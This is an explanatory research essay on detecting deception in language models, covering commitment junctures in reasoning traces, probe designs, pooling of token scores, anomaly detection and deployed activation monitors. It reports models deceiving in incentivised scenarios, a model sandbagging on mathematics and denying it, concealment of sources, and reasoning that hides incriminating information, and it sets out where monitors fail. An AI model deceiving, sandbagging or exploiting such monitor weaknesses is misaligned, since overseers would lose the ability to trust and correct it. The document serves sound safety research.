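A model that reasons in writing could settle on a lie hundreds of words before it answers, or only at the end. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured when this happens in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They put the models in five situations where deceiving someone would benefit them. The model plays a card player who places cards face down and announces their rank, a guide who earns more by keeping someone in a maze, an investment adviser who earns commission on a bad product, a seller who knows about a used car's defects, or a job candidate who can invent a better offer. They never told the models to deceive, and they used a program to label each action by comparing it with the facts.

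To follow a model's reasoning, the researchers keep its first k sentences, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it ends up deceiving:

deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive after one sentence and 35 after the next, the deception rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Merrill and Srivastava call a sentence a commitment juncture if it changes the rate by more than 0.3 in either direction. With 50 samples, the standard error of a change is at most about 0.1, so this threshold is around three standard errors.

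Testing every sentence would take too much compute, so the procedure first searches for a point where the rate exceeds 0.5 and then concentrates on the largest rise found so far. On average it tests 14 or 15 points in each reasoning trace, out of 43 to 70 sentences. Choosing the largest rise among noisy estimates will exaggerate some jumps. In a check on 100 short traces, 50 samples recovered 94% of the jumps found with 100 samples, to within one sentence, but the 50 were drawn from the same 100, which makes agreement more likely.

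| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump towards deception | Average position of the first such jump | Honest traces with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

The frequency of jumps varied even more with the situation, from 2.0% for one model negotiating a job offer to 81.8% for another guiding someone through a maze. The maze figure may include honest mistakes, because the program counts every recommendation off the shortest path as deceptive.

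Human readers could usually see the decision in the text. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when they read a trace up to the sentence before a jump, and in 79% when they also read the jump sentence. In a separate test, readers marked the first sentence where the decision became clear. About a third of the time they answered that no sentence made it clear, but where a majority chose one, it matched the detected jump 97% of the time.

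### Before the jump, and traces without one

A jump might seem to reveal a decision the model had already made. The probabilities suggest otherwise. The deception rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after all the sentences that could come next, weighted by how likely each one is:

rate before = Σ P(next sentence) × rate after that sentence

Suppose the rate is 0.4, and one time in three the model writes "I'll claim these are all sixes", which raises it to 0.9. Otherwise it writes something that lowers it to 0.15. The average is 0.9/3 + 2 × 0.15/3 = 0.4. At the end of the previous sentence, the model's activations are the same in both cases, and the software's random choice of tokens determines which sentence follows. A probe reading that position could at best estimate the 0.4, but could not predict whether the rate in this run would rise or fall.

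*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates the same point with secret choices. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options and told them to secretly choose one and reply only "DONE". The models spread their answers over the ten options when asked later what they had chosen. When the context instead named a secret choice, they gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and added the pick to the text, its later answers matched the pick about 99% of the time. As in the Hangman experiments, the models had no choice of their own to remember when the transcripts were identical, but they could keep to a choice once it was written down.

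A commitment juncture could work in the same way. The model writes a sentence that favours deception, then reads it at later positions from the text or the cache. After the juncture, the information in that sentence would be stored, with a copy in plain words. Before it, the model has a tendency to deceive, strong or weak, which might come from the prompt, its training or its earlier reasoning.

Between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, contain no sharp jump. Some of these may start with a high deception rate, since a rate that begins above 0.7 can't rise by more than 0.3 unless it falls first. GPT-OSS-20B's figures fit this explanation. Only 16% of its deceptive traces jump towards deception, while 71% of its honest traces jump towards honesty. If its traces usually start with a high deception rate, that rate has to fall for the model to be honest.

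Other traces may drift gradually. Seven rises of 0.1 would take the rate from 0.2 to 0.9 without any single rise exceeding the threshold. About two thirds of the changes above 0.1 that Merrill and Srivastava measured were smaller than 0.2, so small steps are common. But we can't tell from their counts of junctures how many traces drifted and how many started high. If the tendency comes from the prompt, a probe could detect it from the first sentence of the reasoning, whereas a drifting trace has no single moment to probe.

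### Recognising a jump from inside the model

Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to recognise jumps, using four of the situations for training and the fifth for testing. One classifier counted words. Another read the final layer's activations at the end of each sentence. A third used attention, measuring how strongly the last token of a sentence attended to that sentence compared with earlier text:

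share = attention per token to this sentence / (attention per token to this sentence + attention per token to earlier text)

It also received measures of how concentrated the attention was and how both quantities changed from one sentence to the next. The table gives average AUROCs for jumps towards deception.

| Model | Words in the current sentence | Activations | Attention | Attention and compressed activations |
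|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |

Word features hardly transferred between tasks, because a card player and an investment adviser use different words to express their decisions. The most useful attention features were changes in where the model attended. Changes in the share of attention alone gave AUROCs from 0.638 to 0.720. In a card-game trace that the researchers examined closely, the model attended more to the sentence it had just written as it moved from weighing tactics to choosing one.

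The comparison slightly favours attention, because the attention features came from every layer and the activations only from the last. A linear probe on a middle layer might have done better. The classifiers were also given the jump sentence, so they detected jumps that had just happened rather than predicting them. Attention features detected jumps towards *honesty* about as well, with AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.711, so they may mark the moment a model reaches a decision, whether honest or deceptive.

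To test for causes, the researchers inserted activations from an honest continuation into selected attention heads while the model processed the deceptive sentence. They chose 8 to 128 heads per model using only the card game. In the other situations, the insertions reduced the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%. Insertions into random heads reduced it by 3% to 29%.

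A stricter control inserted activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces. If the heads matter because they carry an honest or deceptive decision, this should have little effect. It still reduced the probability by 19% to 21% in the three smaller models and by 69% in GPT-OSS-20B, where honest activations reduced it by 77%. Most of the effect in GPT-OSS-20B may therefore come simply from disturbing the heads. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing, because honest activations reduced the probability by about 50% and unrelated deceptive ones by about 20%. Even there, the test measures the probability of one particular sentence, and the model could deceive in other words.

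Merrill and Srivastava tested the effect on behaviour in R1-Distill Qwen-7B by pushing the selected heads in the honest direction for the first 50 tokens after a point where deception was likely. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The model could return to deception once the push ended, so a longer intervention might have reduced the rate further.

### What instructed lies and small models leave open

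In the experiments on instructed lies, the prompt already contains the intention to lie. Llama-3.1-8B only has to retrieve it at the template tokens, and briefly computes how to apply it to the question. A model that deceives without such an instruction has to arrive at the tactic itself. In a version of the insider-trading test, Shkolnikov compared telling the model to conceal its source with giving it only a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful. The model's preference for concealment was higher with the instruction, by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A circuit that carries out an instruction to lie may therefore play a much smaller part when there is no instruction.

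The same scenario provides some evidence that models take the listener's knowledge into account. The preference for concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't already know where the tip came from than when she did. Shkolnikov measured this from the probabilities of the possible answers, so random sampling didn't affect it. A fixed habit of denial wouldn't produce the difference, but the difference shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the question was worded negatively. It also doesn't require an intention stored in advance, since the model could compare the answer with what the manager knows when it replies.

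Findings from smaller models may also not carry over to much larger ones. The work on template tokens and on commitment junctures used models with at most 20 billion parameters. Intervening on 12 heads was enough to stop an 8-billion-parameter model from lying, but averaging out the shared heads had no clear effect in Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models.

None of these experiments tests a model like the bakery model, which learned its lie in training and may deny its belief without weighing whether to. The lie could still form over a few layers each time the model answers, or it could come from separate habits that share no common step.

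## What monitoring brief, distributed computation would require

Averaging token scores, as the Apollo recipe does, nearly erases a signal that lasts for only a few tokens. A developer can avoid this by combining the scores differently, and can easily calculate how many more false alarms this causes. Detecting a signal that moves between layers requires a probe that reads more of the model. If the model has no separate variable for the deception, a monitor may have to examine how the model reached its answer.

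### Combining token scores

Suppose ten adjacent tokens in a 2,000-token response carry a deception signal. An ordinary token's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores are independent, and the signal adds 5 to each of the ten. The mean score of the whole response then rises by

10 × 5 / 2,000 = 0.025

The standard error of that mean is 1/√2,000, or about 0.022, so the mean rises by only about 1.1 standard errors. Honest responses often vary by that much. If the monitor averages only the right ten tokens, the mean rises by 5 and the standard error is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the increase is about 16 standard errors.

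The monitor doesn't know which ten tokens to read, so it has to check them all, and every check can produce a false alarm. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a single token exceeds a threshold that ordinary tokens exceed 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in an honest response of this length is

1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 0.86

If scores follow a normal distribution, raising the threshold to about 4.4 standard deviations limits false alarms to 1% of honest responses. The table shows how many deceptive responses each method would catch at that false-alarm rate.

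| Method | Signal adds 5 to ten adjacent tokens | Signal adds 2 to ten adjacent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 11% | 3% |
| Highest single token | Nearly 100% | 8% |
| Highest mean of ten adjacent tokens | Nearly 100% | 97% |

The window's advantage depends on the noise being independent between tokens. Neighbouring tokens in real text often have similar scores, and if all ten shared the same noise, the window's score would be only 5 standard deviations above normal. The signal tokens must also be close together. If a model recomputed its lie at ten widely separated claims, a ten-token window would usually contain only one of them and its score would be 1.6 standard errors above normal, while the highest single-token score would work as well as before.

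An attention-weighted probe instead learns which tokens to count:

S = Σ a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_i exp(q·h_i)

Here s_j is the score of token j, h_j is its activation vector, and q is a learned vector that determines how much weight the token gets. If the probe gives each signal token 200 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten signal tokens receive about half of the total weight in a 2,000-token response. In a million-token text, they would receive only 0.2%.

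### Probes for long texts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had trouble with this dilution in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, where a harmful request came before, after or between large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

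| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of the highest token scores from several scoring vectors | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
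| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The window probe did almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. But the window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. The moving-average probe missed 5% of those attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A method that works well for short bursts can therefore be poor at detecting something that builds up slowly.

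Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, using the model only for cases where the probe's output was uncertain. One combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. These tests looked for harmful requests from users, which always appear somewhere in the text. A deceptive computation may not appear in the text, so the results support windowed pooling for brief signals but don't show that there is a deception signal to pool.

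A probe also needs to be trained for the way its token scores will be combined. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes fitted on the last token of a text did worse in all six comparisons when scored by the highest score of any token rather than the last token's score. AUROC fell by as much as 0.10 for truthfulness. A direction that works at the last token may represent something else at earlier ones.

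Training a probe on every token raises another difficulty, because the label usually applies to the whole response. Suppose two responses begin with the same hundred honest words and only one goes on to deceive. Ordinary training labels those words deceptive in one response and honest in the other, so it pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, faced the same problem when they trained a probe at Anthropic to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each window a weight in training proportional to

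exp(average score in the window / τ)

where τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Windows that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening correctly even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A harmless exchange that contains one high-scoring window still incurs a large penalty. Using the averaging and the weighting together blocked more attacks than using either alone. The same method could help with deception, since a model may deliberate honestly for many sentences before a commitment juncture.

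Researchers can measure how long a deception signal lasts by scoring the same words in two contexts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows token scores for two texts that differ only in whether the system prompt gives the model an honest or a deceptive persona. Any difference between the scores comes from the persona, so a set of such pairs could help researchers choose the window.

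### Reading more layers and positions

A probe can read several layers at once by joining their activations into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues did this with every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. Reading every layer still takes little compute. They estimate it would take about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion operations per token to run a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

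This helps most if the signal tends to appear at the same layers. In the models that tracked shuffled objects, the layer where the answer became readable depended on the length of the sequence. A probe that sums over all layers would always include the right one, but it would also include noise from the others. Taking the highest score from any layer avoids diluting the signal but needs a stricter threshold, as it does with tokens.

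Hollinsworth and colleagues tested four designs that read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. Two designs apply a separate probe to the last token at each layer and average the results, one using linear probes and the other small neural networks. The third is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. The fourth compresses each token's activations into a few numbers and measures how those numbers vary together over the text. This can reveal a mismatch between two signals, such as belief and assertion, that neither signal shows on its own.

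The two designs that read more tokens also consistently beat those that read only the last token in a test where the lie depends on what the model believed beforehand. Hollinsworth and colleagues found multiple-choice questions that a model always answered the same way, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. After the model answered, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without help. On most of the larger models, though, the small transformer did only slightly better than the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying the hint's influence.

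A follow-up question can also give the model new information to work from. One of the researchers' models had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it. The probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends asking a question before probing when a developer can spare the extra computation, because probes used this way need less training data and generalise well.

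Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching probes to the kinds of deception an organisation expects, but false alarms add up across probes too. Ten independent probes that each flag 1% of honest responses would together flag almost 10% of them. To keep the total near 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.1%.

### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe may compute the answer itself, as a nonlinear probe could in the four-unit example.

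Control tasks help to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe. The researcher keeps the activations but trains the same kind of probe on labels that the model has no reason to represent. For example, one could toss a coin for each fact in a trivia dataset, label every response about that fact heads or tails, and test the probe on new responses about the same facts. A probe can succeed only by learning which label goes with which fact. The useful measure is

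selectivity = accuracy on deception − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on deception provides little evidence that the model represents deception if it also scores 90% on the coin tosses, but much stronger evidence if it scores 55% on them.

Linear probes need this check as well. If an activation vector has more entries than there are training examples, some linear probe will usually fit any set of labels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that, with far more dimensions than examples, logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested. A linear probe's accuracy on new data is more informative than its accuracy on the training data.

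The coin-toss control detects memorisation, but it can't show whether a probe combines facts that the model keeps separate. To test that, a researcher could pick a detail the model represents but has no reason to compare with its beliefs, such as whether the user wrote in capital letters. The label would be 1 if the user wrote in capitals and the model believes the statement, or if neither is true, and 0 otherwise. If a nonlinear probe learned to predict this label as easily as it learned to detect deception, its success on deception would be poor evidence that the model had compared its belief with its assertion.

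A probe that itself compares what the model asserts with what it believes can still help a monitor, but it would also flag lines in a play, since characters often assert things the model believes are false. To avoid this, the probe would also have to detect whether the model means the statement seriously.

### Examining the computation

If no variable represents deception and its parts are hard to read, a developer can try to identify the process that produces the deception. Researchers have several ways to examine a model's computation or the range of behaviour it leads to, but most of their tests don't involve deception.

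| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying attribution graphs | Access to all the model's internals, and labelled reasoning steps | Training replacement parts and building a graph for every step | Reasoning errors |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Examples of behaviour that the developer trusts | Collecting representative examples and investigating false alarms | Faulty rules for answering questions |
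| Weight decomposition | The weights and a sample of text | A long optimisation for each model | Language patterns in small models |
| Resampling from a prefix | The earlier text and a way to grade new continuations | Many runs of the model | Deceptive reasoning and harmful content |

### Graphs of a reasoning step

An attribution graph shows which parts of a model contributed to an output and how strongly they influenced one another. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to look for mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B.

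They first replaced each MLP in the model with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each reasoning step, they built a graph by tracing influence backwards from the model's output to the active features and earlier tokens. They then summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, which layers they were in and how widely the influence was spread. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct.

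On arithmetic, the method had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative and 0.542 for a linear probe. Its advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems, where it scored 0.702 compared with 0.626. Even on arithmetic, catching 95% of the mistakes meant flagging 37% of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation to be a practical verifier.

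Their linear probe is a weak comparison for brief signals because it read the average activation over the whole step. A windowed probe on several layers might have narrowed the gap.

The method is still interesting for deception because it can distinguish processes that produce the same result. A false denial from many weak features and an honest one from a single strong feature would have different graphs, even if the total push towards "no" were equal. However, the signs of error varied between kinds of reasoning task, so signs of lying might also transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another.

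### Departures from trusted behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires no examples of deception. A developer collects cases in which the model behaves acceptably, records what happens inside it, and looks for later cases that differ. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector in the trusted cases, and Σ describes how those activations vary. A change of 5 counts for much more along a direction where trusted cases usually vary by 1 than along one where they vary by 10.

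Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named one set of characters and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. They gave the detector only easy questions with correct-answering characters, then tested whether it could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names. Detection was often easier when they had used just one name for each kind of character, apparently because a detector could recognise the name instead of the process.

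With only trusted cases to learn from, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results depended heavily on the task: some detectors were perfect on addition, but on sentiment classification the average for Llama was only 0.528, even though the model had learned the faulty rule. A detector inspired by Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe did worse than most, averaging 0.642 on Mistral.

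Johnston and colleagues also built detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected its answer. These did worse overall than detectors that used activations directly, but sometimes beat chance where the activation detectors did not. This is modest evidence that measuring influence can reveal something activations alone don't.

Anomaly detection has serious weaknesses as a way to find lies, because it flags anything unusual, including harmless requests on new topics, and treats whatever the trusted examples contain as normal. If a developer didn't know that the bakery model was hiding its belief about the user's gender, the trusted examples could include its false denials.

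### Taking the weights apart

A model can follow a rule without representing it, like the chess program that brings its queen out early. The rule must still be somewhere in the machinery, so researchers have tried to divide a model's weights into separate mechanisms and see which ones it uses on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one method, but it needed a great deal of memory because every mechanism was as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

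W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix multiplies an activation vector x, each piece contributes U(V·x), the vector U scaled by the dot product of V and x. A piece therefore contributes nothing when V·x is zero.

Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method looks for a set in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for each input. It wholly or partly removes the pieces that seem unnecessary for an input and checks that the model's output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made this check stricter by searching for the removals most likely to change the output.

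Researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces. Two of the pieces worked together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several attention heads, so someone studying one head at a time could miss the mechanism. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicted emotions.

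For tacit deception, this could let a monitor detect when a mechanism is used, rather than when a variable is present. But a 70-billion-parameter model is about a thousand times larger than theirs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts, which could in principle be a set of lies.

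Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different components on different inputs. If a model deceives by combining general abilities, such as recalling facts and predicting what a listener will think, the same components would also be active when it teaches or negotiates honestly. A monitor would then have to recognise the combination.

### Sampling other continuations

Resampling, which Merrill and Srivastava used to find commitment junctures, can measure a tendency to deceive even if nothing in the activations represents it.

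OpenAI applies a similar method to whole conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the final answer with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and graded the result automatically. They estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers would break the company's rules on harassment. To check the method, they replayed conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual record. The estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

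Detecting rare behaviour requires many samples. If violations occur in 8.6 of every 100,000 answers, a developer would need about 35,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Fifty continuations from a single point are enough to detect a strong tendency to deceive there, but would probably miss a weak one.

The grader must also be able to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. In the gender experiment, false and true denials look much alike, so resampling would produce more denials without showing which were lies. Resampling is therefore most useful when a program can compare the model's claims with the facts.

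### What laboratories use

By late 2026, the leading laboratories were using activation monitors mainly to detect dangerous requests and answers. Google DeepMind's work on long prompts informed the misuse-prevention probes it has added to user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with classifiers that read activations in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

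Anthropic's system runs a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested it for a month on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In earlier tests, the probe and a text classifier differed more in their judgements than two text classifiers did, so combining a probe with a text classifier caught more attacks.

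Anthropic has also looked for signs of deception during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that checked samples of training transcripts for unusually strong activity in particular features. One feature, related to guilt and shame over wrongdoing, became active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. According to *Section 4b* of the notes, the features also covered deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested. This system is closer to a deception probe, although reviewing training transcripts differs from catching a lie in a live conversation. Training a model against a probe can also weaken the probe.

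Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception, but how reassuring that is depends on how much the monitoring would catch. Anthropic also found that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI now also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools in the company's public services, which takes significant compute. Monitors that read activations and need less compute would be valuable here if they could detect deception reliably.

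### A test with matched networks

Researchers could test whether recomputation itself hides deception by building two networks that produce the same lies through different computations. Each network would play a game that begins with nine cues, each suggesting that the other player is an ally or a rival. The majority of the cues determines which. The network then answers ten questions, truthfully for an ally and falsely for a rival. Filler text between the questions brings the total to 2,000 tokens.

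Limits on attention would determine how each network solves the game. In the storing network, one position attends to all the cues, and the answer positions can attend to that position but not to the cues. In the recomputing network, the answer positions attend to the cues directly but not to one another, and the cue positions can't attend to one another either, so no running total forms. The substitution test could confirm that the storing network relies on its stored result.

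The same probes would then run on both networks, at every layer and with each method of combining token scores. To avoid confusing deception with the player's identity, some games should include rivals to whom the network answers honestly. The results would distinguish these possibilities:

| If this is true | The probes should show |
|---|---|
| Recomputation itself hides deception | Much lower scores on the recomputing network at every layer and position |
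| A probe needs only a readable variable at some point | Similar best scores on both networks, but at different layers or positions |
| Short duration is the main problem | Poor results from averaging on both networks, but good results from reading the right tokens |

The second and third rows can both be true, and the evidence so far points that way.

A third network could test what happens when lies have no common variable. It would use a separate set of weights for each of five topics, each trained independently. Researchers would train the probes on lies about four topics and test them on the fifth. If the probes transferred in the first two networks but not in this one, the lack of a common mechanism would explain the failure better than recomputation would.

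All three networks would need to answer equally well, since a probe may fail on a network that hasn't learned the game. With 500 lies and 500 honest responses, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 between networks would be clear. Each comparison should include several training runs, because the order of the training data alone can change how a network solves a task. Researchers could then impose the same limits on attention while fine-tuning a large pretrained model, to see whether the results hold in a network that already has many other ways to represent the game.
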